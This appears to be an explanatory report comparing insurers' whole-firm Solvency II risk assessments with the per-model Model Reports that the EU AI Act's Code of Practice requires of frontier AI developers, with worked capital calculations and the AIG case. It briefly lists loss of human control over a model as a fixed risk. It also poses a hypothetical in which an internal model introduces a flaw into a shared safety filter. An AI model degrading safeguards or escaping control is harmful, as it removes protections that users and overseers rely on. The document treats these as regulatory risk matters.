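# Whole-firm and per-model risk self-assessment in insurance and frontier AI

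## What is the difference between assessing a whole firm and assessing one model?

Insurers in the European Union and developers of the most capable AI models both have to assess the risks their business creates, but they differ in how much a single assessment covers. An insurance group might include one company that sells life cover and another that sells motor and property cover. At least once a year, the group assesses the risks of all that business together in an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). These might include a stock-market fall that hurts the life company, a storm that damages cars and houses on the same night, and a computer failure that stops both companies paying claims. By contrast, under the EU's code of practice, a developer with three frontier models on the European market writes a Model Report for each one, justifying why that model's risks are acceptable. It may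 cover several models in one report only where nobody could understand its risk work on one model without reference to another.

The insurance example has to be a group because EU law generally does not allow one insurer to be authorised for both life and non-life business. *Pursuit of life and non-life insurance activity*, a page of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) rulebook, lists some exceptions.

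An ORSA is a single assessment of everything a company does that creates material risk, including how those activities affect each other, whereas a Model Report covers only one model.

### What an insurer assesses

Solvency II is the EU's body of law on the capital, governance and supervision of insurers. An insurer takes money now in return for promises it may have to keep decades later, and its customers cannot check whether it will be able to keep them. Solvency II therefore requires each insurer to hold a minimum amount of capital. The main measure is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the amount an insurer needs to survive a loss so severe that it is expected only once in 200 years. Insurers calculate it with a standard formula or their own model.

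A formula written for a whole industry will fit some insurers badly, and the ORSA is partly a check on that. Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, gives the assessment three parts. The insurer works out its overall solvency needs, given its actual risks, the limits it has set on risk-taking and its business strategy. It examines whether it continuously meets the legal capital requirements. It also judges how far its real risks depart from the assumptions behind its SCR.

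The scope is wide. Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, an insurer has to address every material risk, whether or not the SCR captures it and whether or not anyone can put a number on it. It gives a figure for the capital it needs and describes the other means it will use, since capital is a poor remedy for some problems. (More capital does little for an insurer whose claims system keeps failing.)

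EIOPA's *Supervision of the system of governance* explains that the same duties apply to a group as a whole. The group's ORSA must cover material risks from all its companies and the dependencies between them, and EIOPA warns in its guidelines that some risks may be larger at group level than inside any one company. Each insurer in the group must still produce its own ORSA, although supervisors can let the group put several into a single document.

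The ORSA is the insurer's own view of its position, which the supervisor reads alongside the SCR. Article 45 expressly rules out using it to set a capital requirement.

EIOPA is about to shorten its Solvency II guidelines. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association, counts about 83 proposed deletions among 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA. EIOPA says the deleted text repeats the revised law or describes what insurers already do routinely. The revised guidelines take effect on 30 January 2027. Insurers will still have to carry out an ORSA because the directive requires it.

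### What an AI developer assesses

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and which other companies can build into their own products. The strictest of these rules apply to models "with systemic risk". The definition, which appears in *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, covers risks specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and companies that depend on the model. In finance, by contrast, "systemic risk" usually refers to the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others.

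This classification applies to individual models, not to the company. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

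Article 55 also requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from the development, sale or use of "models". The plural is weak evidence that a developer must consider its models together, because statutes often use the plural to mean "any such model".

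The Act contains little detail on how to do this; most of it is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" here) covers systemic risk, and the full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories commit to identifying a model's systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and holding the model back or adding safeguards if they are not. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer adds any others it finds.

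Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Code's own objectives, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, acknowledge that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 attaches a presumption of compliance to European harmonised standards, which are a separate instrument. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, both describe a presumption of compliance for signatories, which gives them a stronger position than the texts support.

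By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show that all 21 signed that chapter, because developers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk may choose whether to sign it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The chapter almost certainly applies to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, since CSET counted models from all three in the systemic-risk class in 2025. Meta declined to sign, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

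The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Martino Lena explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

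### Company-wide methods, model-by-model findings

Like insurers, AI developers do some of their assessment at the level of the whole company. The Code also requires each developer to write a company-wide document, the Safety and Security Framework, that takes into account all the models it is developing, selling or using. The Framework contains the developer's criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers based on what a model can do, and the safeguards required at each tier. It also contains an estimate of when the developer expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The developer reviews the Framework periodically and considers how it expects to build and use its models over the following year.

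All of this concerns method. The developer decides later whether risk is acceptable, and it does so separately for each model. It applies its criteria to the systemic risks stemming from "the model", proceeds only if those risks are acceptable, and gives its reasons in that model's report. A company could apply one sound Framework to five models, correctly find each of them acceptable, and never have considered the five together.

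The exception for joint reports does not close this gap. It depends on whether the AI Office could understand the developer's risk work on one model without knowing about another, not on whether the two models' risks compound. A developer that writes a joint report also has no express duty to reach a joint finding.

Assessing each model separately makes sense because a developer decides whether to release a particular model, and most of the evidence comes from tests on that model. A report on the whole company could also hide one dangerous model among several harmless ones. An insurer, by contrast, generally has one pool of capital to back all its policies. A very bad year in motor insurance leaves less money to pay for burnt houses, so an assessment of one product line could not establish whether the company will survive. An AI developer has no such pool, so its risks need adding up only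 if its models can fail together or harm the same people.

An ORSA mainly concerns threats to the insurer's ability to meet its obligations, while a Model Report concerns harm to the public, which may not affect the developer's finances.

| | ORSA | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | The insurer and, at group level, all the companies in the group | One model, in all its relevant versions; several models only under the joint-report exception |
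| Risks covered | All material risks to the insurer or group, whether or not it can quantify them | Systemic risks to the public: the four fixed ones and any others the developer identifies |
| What is added up | Risks across all business lines and companies, including their effects on each other | The different systemic risks of that model |
| What the result is compared with | The insurer's capital and other means, its own risk limits and the legal capital requirements | Acceptance criteria that the developer sets in its Framework |

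The standards in the last row differ in who sets them. An insurer sets its own risk limits, but it must also meet an SCR that the law sets at a one-in-200-year loss. The Code has no equivalent figure. Developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as CSET points out, though they must justify their criteria and set them before applying them to a release.

### Three things that "aggregate" can mean

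Much of the confusion about whether AI developers already add up their risks comes from the word "aggregate", which people use for three different sums.

One kind of total combines the different risks of a single model, which might give some help to a person planning a cyberattack and some to a person planning a disinformation campaign. The Code requires a developer to judge each identified risk and also the "overall systemic risk", and to explain in its Framework how it reaches that overall judgement. It gives no formula for doing so. An insurer can add losses from motor claims and house fires in euros, but there is no obvious unit for adding a biological risk to a risk of manipulation.

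Another is the total risk across many deployments of one model. A single model may run in the developer's chatbot, in its coding tool and in thousands of products that other companies sell. Suppose that a harmful failure occurs once in every ten million conversations. A test of a hundred thousand conversations will probably miss it, but it will happen about a hundred times in a billion conversations. The Code gives developers reason to consider this total as well. It defines "model" to include all the versions that together make up the risk, and its list of possible risk sources includes the number of users and the model's interactions with other AI systems. The total belongs in the Model Report, though developers may not estimate it well.

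The widest total is a developer's aggregate risk, which covers all its models, all their deployments and its internal use of them, including models it has not released. This is the closest counterpart to what a group ORSA covers. The Code counts a developer's own use of a model as "use", so the assessment of that model can include internal use. But no step in the Code ends in a finding that the total risk across models is acceptable.

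The total might matter when models share a safeguard. Suppose three models rely on the same filter to block requests for help with weapons, and the developer uses a fourth, unreleased model to maintain the filter's code. Each of the three Model Reports could accurately describe how well the filter works for that model, but a flaw introduced by the fourth model would still disable the protection on all three at once. Engineers and risk managers call a fault like this, which affects several systems together, a common cause.

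Insurers face the same three sums. One home policy covers fire, theft and storm. One storm can hit thousands of home policies in the same region. One parent company can own the separate insurers of the same households' homes, cars and lives. An ORSA has to include all three sums where they are material. When an AI developer reports that it has assessed "aggregate" risk, it may mean only one of them, and evidence for one cannot stand in for the others. For example, a careful count of one model's users is no help in assessing a filter that the model shares with two others.

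## How does an insurer combine all its risks in one assessment?

EU law sets out what an insurer's ORSA must establish but leaves most of the method to the insurer. The insurer lists its material risks, measures or describes each one, combines them, tests the result against bad scenarios, and compares the capital it needs with the capital it has. Combining the risks is the hardest step. A stock-market crash and a wave of early deaths will probably not happen in the same year, so an insurer can hold less capital than the sum of the two losses. How much less depends on how often such losses coincide, and insurers have little data on that for the rare years of extreme losses, which matter most.

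### The three parts of Article 45

Overall solvency needs are the insurer's own view of how much capital and other protection its business requires. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which sets out the ORSA guidelines with explanations, allows insurers to assess these needs with anything from simple stress tests to an elaborate economic model. The insurer also chooses its own safety level, so one that wants a high credit rating, for instance, may aim to survive worse than a 1-in-200 loss. The SCR covers losses over one year, but the insurer has to project its needs at least as far ahead as its business plan, and further where a risk builds up slowly.

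The second part, continuous compliance, leaves the insurer less freedom because it has to apply the legal rules for valuing assets and liabilities. The insurer checks that it will meet its capital requirements throughout the planning period, not only on the day it draws up its accounts. If some of its capital is long-term debt that falls due in two years, it may comply comfortably today and still need a plan to replace that debt. Article 45, as EIOPA reproduces it, extends the check to technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for the claims it expects to pay.

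In the third part, the insurer must compare its business with the assumptions behind the SCR calculation, including those about which losses occur together. It can start with a qualitative assessment, and needs to quantify any gap only if it looks significant. EIOPA warns against measuring the gap by subtracting the SCR from overall solvency needs, because the two figures may rest on different safety levels, time horizons and planned responses to trouble.

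An insurer that finds a significant gap can change its business to match the standard formula, apply to replace some of the formula's parameters with its own, develop an internal model, or take less risk. Since the ORSA cannot set a capital requirement, a supervisor who thinks the SCR is too low has to use a separate legal power to impose a capital add-on.

Article 45 also makes the ORSA part of the insurer's strategy. For example, before an insurer enters a new line of business, EIOPA expects it to work out how its last assessment would change, though the insurer doesn't have to redo the whole assessment.

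### Listing and measuring the risks

The list includes risks beyond the quantifiable ones behind the SCR, such as damage to the insurer's reputation, a badly chosen strategy, weaknesses in its management and controls, and commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. The standard formula also leaves out some financial risks. For example, it applies no charge for the risk that investors lose confidence in an EU government's bonds if the government issued them in its own currency. An insurer with most of its money in one such government's bonds could therefore have a low SCR and still face serious losses if those bonds fell in value.

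For each material risk, the insurer decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it, or both. The usual way to reduce a risk is reinsurance, in which a second insurer agrees to pay part of the claims. EIOPA expects the insurer to examine whether such protection transfers the risk, and whether the systems and controls it relies on would still work in a crisis.

An insurer can measure a risk with a precise figure, a range or a reasoned judgement. Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, describes two common approaches in comments included in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026). (US state regulators set common standards through the NAIC, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.) One approach is to simulate thousands of possible years and read the loss for any chosen probability off the resulting curve. The other,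 for a company without such a model, is to write down perhaps ten scenarios for the coming year, from the most likely to a very bad shock, and estimate what each would cost.

Both approaches produce an amount of money for each risk the insurer can quantify. Other risks can only be described, so no formula can combine them with the rest. The insurer lists these beside the total in the finished assessment and explains how it manages them.

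### The aggregation formula

The standard formula sorts most of an insurer's risks into five modules. Market risk covers losses from changes in share prices, interest rates and other market values. Default risk covers reinsurers, banks and others that fail to pay what they owe. Life, health and non-life risk cover the possibility that each kind of insurance costs more than expected. The insurer calculates a 1-in-200 loss for each module and combines the results with a formula from Annex IV of the Solvency II Directive, *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009):

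SCR = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ )

SCRᵢ is the capital for one module, and Corrᵢⱼ is the correlation between two modules, which measures how closely their losses move together. The sum covers every pair of modules, including each module paired with itself, where the correlation is 1. Strictly, this gives the Basic SCR. The insurer then adds a charge for operational risk, such as failed systems and fraud, and adjusts for losses it can pass on to policyholders or offset against tax.

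Annex IV fixes a correlation for each of the ten pairs of different modules:

| Correlation | Pairs of modules |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Non-life with default |
| 0.25 | Market with each of the other four; default with life and with health; life with health |
| 0 | Non-life with life and with health |

The highest figure, 0.5, is between non-life and default risk. One plausible reason is that a huge storm causes many claims and also strains the reinsurers that help pay them. The figure between life and non-life risk is zero, so the formula treats a bad year for deaths as unrelated to a bad year for storms and car crashes.

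A life insurer might need €100 million for market risk, €60 million for life risk and €40 million for default risk, with a correlation of 0.25 between any two of these modules. The modules paired with themselves contribute 100² + 60² + 40² = 15,200. Each pair of different modules counts twice, once in each order, so these pairs contribute 2 × 0.25 × (100 × 60 + 100 × 40 + 60 × 40) = 6,200. The total is 21,400, and its square root gives a combined requirement of about €146 million. The plain sum is €200 million, so the insurer's diversification benefit is about €54 million.

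The benefit depends heavily on the correlations. Here is the same insurer with other values applied to all three pairs:

| Correlation between each pair | Combined capital (€ million) | Diversification benefit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 77 |
| 0.25 | 146 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 166 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 184 | 16 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

If the correlation is 1, the worst losses all happen together and the insurer needs the full €200 million. If it is 0, the losses are unrelated, but the insurer still needs more than the €100 million for its largest risk because several moderately bad results can coincide.

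Correlations can also be negative. If people live longer than an insurer expected, it pays more in pensions but pays out later on policies that cover death. A US worksheet in NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) combines life risk and longevity risk with the same kind of square root and a correlation of −0.25. Two risks of €60 million each would then combine to only about €73 million.

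The square root comes from the way standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary, combine. If losses follow the normal distribution, a 1-in-200 loss lies about 2.58 standard deviations above the average, both for each risk and for the total. The square of the total's standard deviation equals the sum, over all pairings of risks, of the correlation times the two standard deviations. Taking the square root and multiplying each standard deviation by 2.58 gives the Annex IV formula. But insurance losses often do not follow a normal distribution. For example, a company may have nine quiet years and then one catastrophic storm. The formula is therefore an approximation, and it can be a poor one in the extreme cases that the SCR is meant to cover.

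### Why calm years mislead

Suppose a financial crisis comes on average one year in twenty. It causes heavy losses on an insurer's investments and also bankrupts several companies that owe the insurer money. In all other years, investment losses and defaults are unrelated. A ten-year record will contain no crisis about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of ten). An insurer with no crisis in its record would estimate a correlation close to zero, and the estimate would be accurate for the years in that record. But the SCR is meant to cover losses in the worst year in 200, which is likely to be a crisis year.

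If the life insurer above used a correlation of 0 for all its risks and the right figure for a crisis was 0.75, it would hold €123 million when it needed €184 million. A longer record helps an insurer estimate correlations, but markets, products and the companies it deals with change over the decades, so older data may not reflect its current business.

In its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual*, NAIC (2025) says that working out how risks relate to each other is one of the most difficult parts of modelling an insurer, and cautions that history may be a poor guide. Experts do not agree on the right correlation for some assets, such as collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans. In August 2026, US regulators were preparing to ask for comments on that correlation. According to NAIC, the American Academy of Actuaries had reviewed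 the literature and found no consensus.

The official European correlations are judgements too, and regulators revise them. The standard formula also uses correlations to combine smaller risks within each module, and PwC's *Regulatory watch Solvency II* describes draft rules that would lower some of those within market risk. Lower correlations give an insurer a larger diversification benefit, so it needs less capital for the same investments.

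EIOPA lets an insurer use correlations in its ORSA that suit its business better than the official ones, as long as it records how it set them. This helps an insurer that knows its reinsurers all depend on the same few markets. An insurer might also be tempted to choose the correlations that give the smallest total, which is one reason to test the result in another way.

### Stressing the total and comparing it with capital

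A stress test doesn't need a correlation because it starts from an event. The insurer supposes, for example, that share prices halve, and then works out all the losses that would follow. It might lose €90 million on its investments, €40 million when a reinsurer fails, and €30 million because worried customers cancel their policies. The total is €160 million, more than the €146 million from the formula, although no single loss exceeds its own module's figure. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the event. A reverse stress test helps a little, because the insurer starts from its own insolvency and looks for combinations of events that would cause it.

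The insurer may count on its own responses to a crisis, such as selling assets or raising new capital, but it has to check that they would work at the time. EIOPA mentions that other insurers may be trying to raise money at the same moment, which would make a plan to sell shares much less useful.

In the last step, the insurer compares its capital needs with its "own funds", the legal term for the capital it has available. The quality of this capital matters as well as the amount, because some kinds absorb losses more reliably than others.

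Suppose the life insurer above has own funds of €190 million and an SCR of €146 million, leaving aside operational risk and the other adjustments. Its own funds exceed the SCR by €44 million. In its ORSA, it judges that a market crash would badly affect its particular reinsurers, so it raises the correlation between market and default risk from 0.25 to 0.75. This increases the total to €159 million. It then adds €15 million for the risk on its government bonds, which the standard formula leaves out. Its overall solvency needs are now €174 million, and its margin is €16 million. It still complies with the law, but it would have good reason to reconsider paying a large dividend.

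The supervisor receives the outcome in an ORSA supervisory report. Article 306 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), which contains the detailed Solvency II rules, specifies four things that the report has to present:

- the results, in words and figures, and the conclusions the insurer draws from them;
- the methods and main assumptions;
- the overall solvency needs, compared with the regulatory capital requirements and the insurer's own funds;
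- the extent to which the SCR fails to reflect quantifiable risks, with a figure where the deviation is significant.

For the life insurer, the report would have to show the €174 million, the €146 million and the €190 million together. It would also have to disclose the changed correlation and the charge for government bonds, so that a supervisor who disagreed with the 0.75 correlation could challenge it.

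### Risks that exist only in a group

Article 246 of the directive also applies these requirements at group level. A collection of the companies' separate ORSAs would not satisfy it, because combining companies creates new diversification and new risks.

Suppose the life insurer has a sister company that sells motor and property cover. The sister needs €40 million for market risk, €80 million for non-life risk and €20 million for default risk. With the Annex IV correlations, its total is about €110 million, so the two companies' separate requirements add up to €256 million. If the group adds the two companies' figures within each module and then applies the formula once, it gets about €232 million. The €24 million difference is a further diversification benefit, which arises largely because the formula treats life and non-life losses as unrelated. Real groups work from consolidated accounts,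 which is more complicated.

The diversification benefit is real only if money can reach the company that needs it. Suppose the group has €260 million of capital, €180 million in the life company and €80 million in the motor company. That is more than the €232 million it needs as a group, and more than the €256 million the companies need separately, but the motor company is still €30 million short. The life company has €34 million to spare, so the group can cover the shortfall if it is free to move the money. A supervisor might block the transfer to protect the life company's customers, or another country's law might forbid it. EIOPA therefore requires the group to record how it assessed whether capital is available and transferable, and any planned transfers that would materially affect one of its companies. The group must also analyse whether the diversification it assumes is reasonable.

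Other risks come from the links between companies. EIOPA lists several kinds.

Contagion is the spread of trouble from one part of a group to another. If a group's motor insurer mistreats its customers and newspapers report it, customers of the group's life insurer may cash in their policies because the two share a brand, even though nothing has gone wrong at the life insurer.

Transactions inside the group can make a risk seem to disappear. The motor company might buy reinsurance against storms from another company in the group. Its own accounts then show less storm risk, but the group has as much as before. Loans between companies have a similar effect, since the lender may count a loan as a safe asset when its repayment depends on another company in the group. Outsourcing also matters, since one service company may handle claims for every insurer in the group.

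Concentration is easiest to see at the level of the whole group. Five insurers in a group might each hold bonds from the same bank, well within their own limits, but together hold so many that the bank's failure would be a disaster. A complicated group structure is itself a risk, partly because it makes such exposures hard to find.

The group ORSA also has to cover material risks from companies that no insurance supervisor oversees individually, if they fall within group supervision. These unregulated companies do not write their own ORSAs. How closely the group examines each one depends on what it does. EIOPA contrasts a holding company that only owns shares in subsidiaries with an unregulated company that sets strategy for the rest of the group. The group also has to include material risks from insurers outside the EU, even where local restrictions limit or delay access to information.

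To get its supervisors' approval for a single ORSA document, a group must list the subsidiaries it includes and explain why, show how their boards took part, and explain how a supervisor can separate one company's assessment from the rest. The group may leave out some subsidiaries, which then report individually. Each subsidiary's own assessment must still include the group risks that could materially affect it, and a strong result for the whole group doesn't replace a finding about a weak subsidiary.

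### The American version

The ORSA in the United States has much the same purpose, but the NAIC manual of December 2025 is even less prescriptive about method. An insurer's summary report has three sections: how it manages risk, how large its risks are in normal and stressed conditions, and whether the group has enough capital now and over its business plan. The insurer chooses how to measure capital and combine risks. NAIC lists a correlation matrix and a plain sum as options, and accepts full, partial or no diversification, provided that the insurer describes what it did. The manual sets no standard stress tests and has no equivalent of the EU duty to test the assumptions behind one legally defined capital formula.

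The scope also differs. The US requirement generally exempts insurers with annual premiums under $500 million and groups with premiums under $1 billion. Many groups can also split their reports. For example, a group that manages its life and property insurers under different risk frameworks can write a report for each, but the capital assessment must still cover the whole insurance group. Non-insurance businesses are included if they pose material risks to the insurer.

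The NAIC's concerns about group capital are close to the European ones. It tells groups to consider contagion, concentration, complexity and restrictions on moving capital, and to eliminate "double gearing", the use of the same capital as a buffer in two companies at once. If a parent with €100 million of capital invests €60 million of it in a subsidiary's shares, the two companies' accounts may show a combined €160 million, but only €100 million is available to absorb losses.

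A new edition of the manual, dated December 2026, requires insurers to summarise how much each material risk contributes to their capital needs. In a letter included in NAIC's meeting papers, the American Council of Life Insurers objected that its members usually plan capital as a total, and that dividing it among risks after diversification, reinsurance and hedging would be artificial. Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, who co-chairs the group responsible for the manual, replied that a capital assessment is much more meaningful when regulators can see which risks are using up the capital. According to NAIC, regulators adopted the change in July 2026.

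There are three defensible answers to how much of the example life insurer's €146 million is due to market risk. The insurer would need €100 million for market risk alone. Market risk makes up half of the plain sum of the risks, so a proportional share of the total would be €73 million. Removing market risk would save only €66 million, because the insurer would still need €80 million for its other two risks. A regulator can learn from any of these figures that market risk is the largest contributor, as long as the insurer explains which method it used.

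### What changes in January 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 keeps the three parts of Article 45 and adds to them, but it does not change the correlations in Annex IV. Member states must apply the directive from 30 January 2027.

Every insurer will have to analyse the wider economy and financial markets, including inflation, interest rates, its connections with other financial companies, and catastrophes such as pandemics. It will also have to assess whether it could pay its debts on time under stress. An insurer can have plenty of capital, meaning assets worth far more than it owes, and still miss a payment because it cannot sell those assets quickly.

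A new Article 45a requires insurers with a material exposure to climate change to examine at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above it, and to analyse their effects at least every three years. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from this requirement and may carry out the ORSA every two years, while most insurers must do so annually.

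The revised Article 246 states expressly that a group's ORSA covers all insurance activities, material non-insurance activities, and the interdependencies between the risks that arise from them. Much of this was already in EIOPA's guidelines and will now be in the directive itself.

The largest change of principle applies only when a supervisor makes a reasoned request. An insurer may then have to analyse how its own activities could affect financial markets and become a source of systemic risk in the financial sense. For instance, if many large insurers sold the same bonds in a crisis, they could drive the price down for everyone. Article 45 has until now dealt with risks to the insurer. Analysing the risks an insurer poses to others brings that part of the ORSA closer to the question an AI developer has to address in a Model Report.

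## Has whole-firm assessment caught risks that narrower checks on insurers missed?

There is good evidence that separate checks on an insurance group's companies can miss a danger to the whole group, but much weaker evidence that an ORSA would catch it. The best-known case, the near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) in 2008, happened before American insurers had to write ORSAs. Supervisors have since found gaps in many of these assessments, and much of the evidence on their effects is insurers' own opinion.

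### What went wrong at AIG

In 2008 AIG consisted of 71 US insurance companies and 176 other financial companies around the world, according to NAIC's *Group Supervision* (2023). State supervisors monitored the solvency of the US insurers. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the group as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank.

GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, traces AIG's trouble mainly to two businesses.

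One was AIG Financial Products, a unit that sold credit default swaps on securities backed by pools of debt, including mortgages. The buyer of a swap pays a fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if the debt goes bad. *September 2008*, by the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded that deregulation had barred state supervisors from regulating the swaps, although they worked much like insurance. AIG set aside no capital for them. It also had to hand over collateral if the debts lost value or its own credit rating fell, so it could run out of cash long before anyone knew the final losses.

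The other business was securities lending. AIG's life insurers lent out bonds and took cash as collateral. AIG put about 65% of that cash into mortgage-backed securities, although borrowers could get their cash back within 120 days, and sometimes on demand. A cautious insurer would have put it into safe assets that are easy to sell. Suppose an insurer lends a bond, takes $102 in cash and buys a mortgage security that then falls to $80. When the borrower returns the bond, the insurer has to find the other $22 elsewhere.

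The details of AIG's lending come from *Memorandum for the Record* (Noonan, 2010), the inquiry's notes of an interview with Eric Dinallo, who had run New York's insurance department. AIG pooled the lending at the parent-company level, and New York had authority over only 8.5% of the pool. Dinallo's department could examine the parent only if it had reason to think the parent's business might seriously affect a New York insurer, and if the insurer could not supply the information. Otherwise it knew only what the OTS told it.

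Even so, the state supervisors found the lending problem. New York staff came across a disclosure they did not understand, and in September 2007 the states told AIG to shrink the programme. It fell from a peak of $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008, Life Insurance International reported. An ordinary check on the insurers had found one of the two big risks a year before the crisis, but AIG was unwinding it too slowly. The states had no comparable view of the other risk, the swaps.

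When US mortgage values fell, both businesses lost money at the same time, and each made the other's position worse. Worries about the swaps led borrowers to return the bonds they had borrowed and demand their cash back, which Dinallo compared to a bank run. The lending losses used up cash that AIG needed as collateral for the swaps. GAO estimates that in July and August 2008 AIG used $9.3 billion of its cash to support its life insurers and post collateral.

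By the second week of September, AIG had about $9 billion in cash, while the group had more than a trillion dollars of assets. The group's insurers held most of its cash, and their supervisors restricted transfers to the parent. On 15 September the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which then needed another $20 billion. The Federal Reserve authorised a loan of up to $85 billion the next day, and the government eventually made $182.3 billion available.

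AIG's insurers were less healthy than their state supervisors' account of the crisis suggests. In March 2009, Insurance Journal (2009) printed the supervisors' argument that the crisis came mainly from Financial Products, whose contracts had a face value of about $2.7 trillion, and not from the insurers they regulated. That is fair about the swaps, but AIG also accounted for 45%, or roughly $27 billion, of the $59.6 billion in investment losses that the US life insurance industry realised in 2008, according to GAO's *Insurance Markets* (2013). NAIC credits the restrictions on transfers with protecting AIG's policyholders. They probably helped, but federal money also went into the insurers, and it is hard to know how the policyholders would have fared without it.

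### Would an ORSA have made a difference?

A group ORSA would have had to include Financial Products, because it must cover even unregulated companies if their risks are material to the group. A stress test of a fall in mortgage values would have shown losses on both the swaps and the lending at the same time. AIG might then have seen that both businesses depended on mortgage values, and that its spare cash was in companies that could not freely share it.

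But AIG already had a group-wide supervisor, the OTS, and this did not help. The OTS had sought recognition in Europe in that role, yet its former director, John Reich, likened its oversight of AIG to "a gnat on an elephant". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the agency carried out a limited review of the swaps, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a closer look. A week after that review, Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral. The OTS began an in-depth review only ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for a rescue.

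AIG also disclosed the swaps, describing them and giving their total amount in its annual reports. Yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG's senior managers were ignorant of the contracts' terms and risks. The same managers would have been responsible for an ORSA. If they thought the swaps were safe, they could have written an assessment that looked complete but listed the swaps as a minor risk.

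The AIG case is therefore strong evidence that someone has to examine a group as a whole, but it does little to show that a self-assessment would be enough.

American regulators changed both their own powers and the duties of insurers. In December 2010 the NAIC amended its model law on insurance groups, after a review that drew on AIG. According to GAO, the main changes gave supervisors more access to information about an insurer's sister companies, a new report on risks from anywhere in the group, and funding for "supervisory colleges", in which the different supervisors of one group work together. The NAIC adopted its first ORSA manual in March 2012 and a model ORSA law that September, and the requirement took effect in 2015. One of ORSA's two stated goals was a group-level view of risk and capital. AIG was only one reason for these reforms, since the NAIC was also reviewing how other countries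 supervised insurers.

### Why capital formulas miss new risks

AIG's swaps escaped insurance capital requirements because the law left them out, but a newer risk can also escape because the capital formula has no suitable category for it. *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation* (Hausruckinger and Hanika, 2026), published in the NAIC's *Journal of Insurance Regulation*, compares how EU and US rules treat new and fast-changing risks in four areas: capital and investment rules, the ORSA, supervision of the insurance sector as a whole, and public disclosure. It also analyses documents from the EU's review of Solvency II between 2019 and 2025. The study compares rules and earlier research, so it cannot establish whether the ORSA makes insurers less likely to fail.

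They object that regulators calibrate capital formulas on past data. A formula multiplies the size of an exposure by a fixed factor, or applies a fixed shock. For example, to calculate the capital it needs for unexpected deaths, an EU life insurer assumes that death rates permanently rise by 15%. Regulators can choose such a figure sensibly for risks with long records, but a new risk has none.

Cyberattacks are a good example. As of 2025, neither the EU nor the US formula had a separate module for them. Insurers count them under operational risk or under the insurance they sell. According to research by Eling and Schnell (2020), cited by Hausruckinger and Hanika, this tends to understate the danger. A few attacks cause enormous losses, and one attack can hit many customers at once.

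Regulators can add a module later, but this takes time. The US formula for property insurers gained a category for hurricanes and earthquakes in 2017, 25 years after Hurricane Andrew shook the industry.

The ORSA's wider scope and longer horizon allow insurers to consider new risks and give the supervisor an early view of them. For example, an insurer might sell cyber cover to thousands of businesses that use the same cloud provider as its own claims system. One outage would bring in many claims and stop the insurer from paying them. The EU formula treats these as separate insurance and operational risks, but in an ORSA the insurer can assess the outage as a single event.

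An insurer can also add new risks to an internal model if its supervisor approves. At the end of 2023, only 31 groups and 148 individual insurers in the EU used an internal model, though they wrote more than half of the market's premiums. For most other insurers, the ORSA is the main place to consider a risk that the formula misses.

Supervisors can require insurers to hold extra capital for risks that a capital formula does not capture. Germany's financial supervisor did this in 2023 with the life insurer Signal Iduna because of weaknesses in its cyber and IT security. Hausruckinger and Hanika do not say whether an ORSA identified those weaknesses.

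### What supervisors found when they read ORSAs

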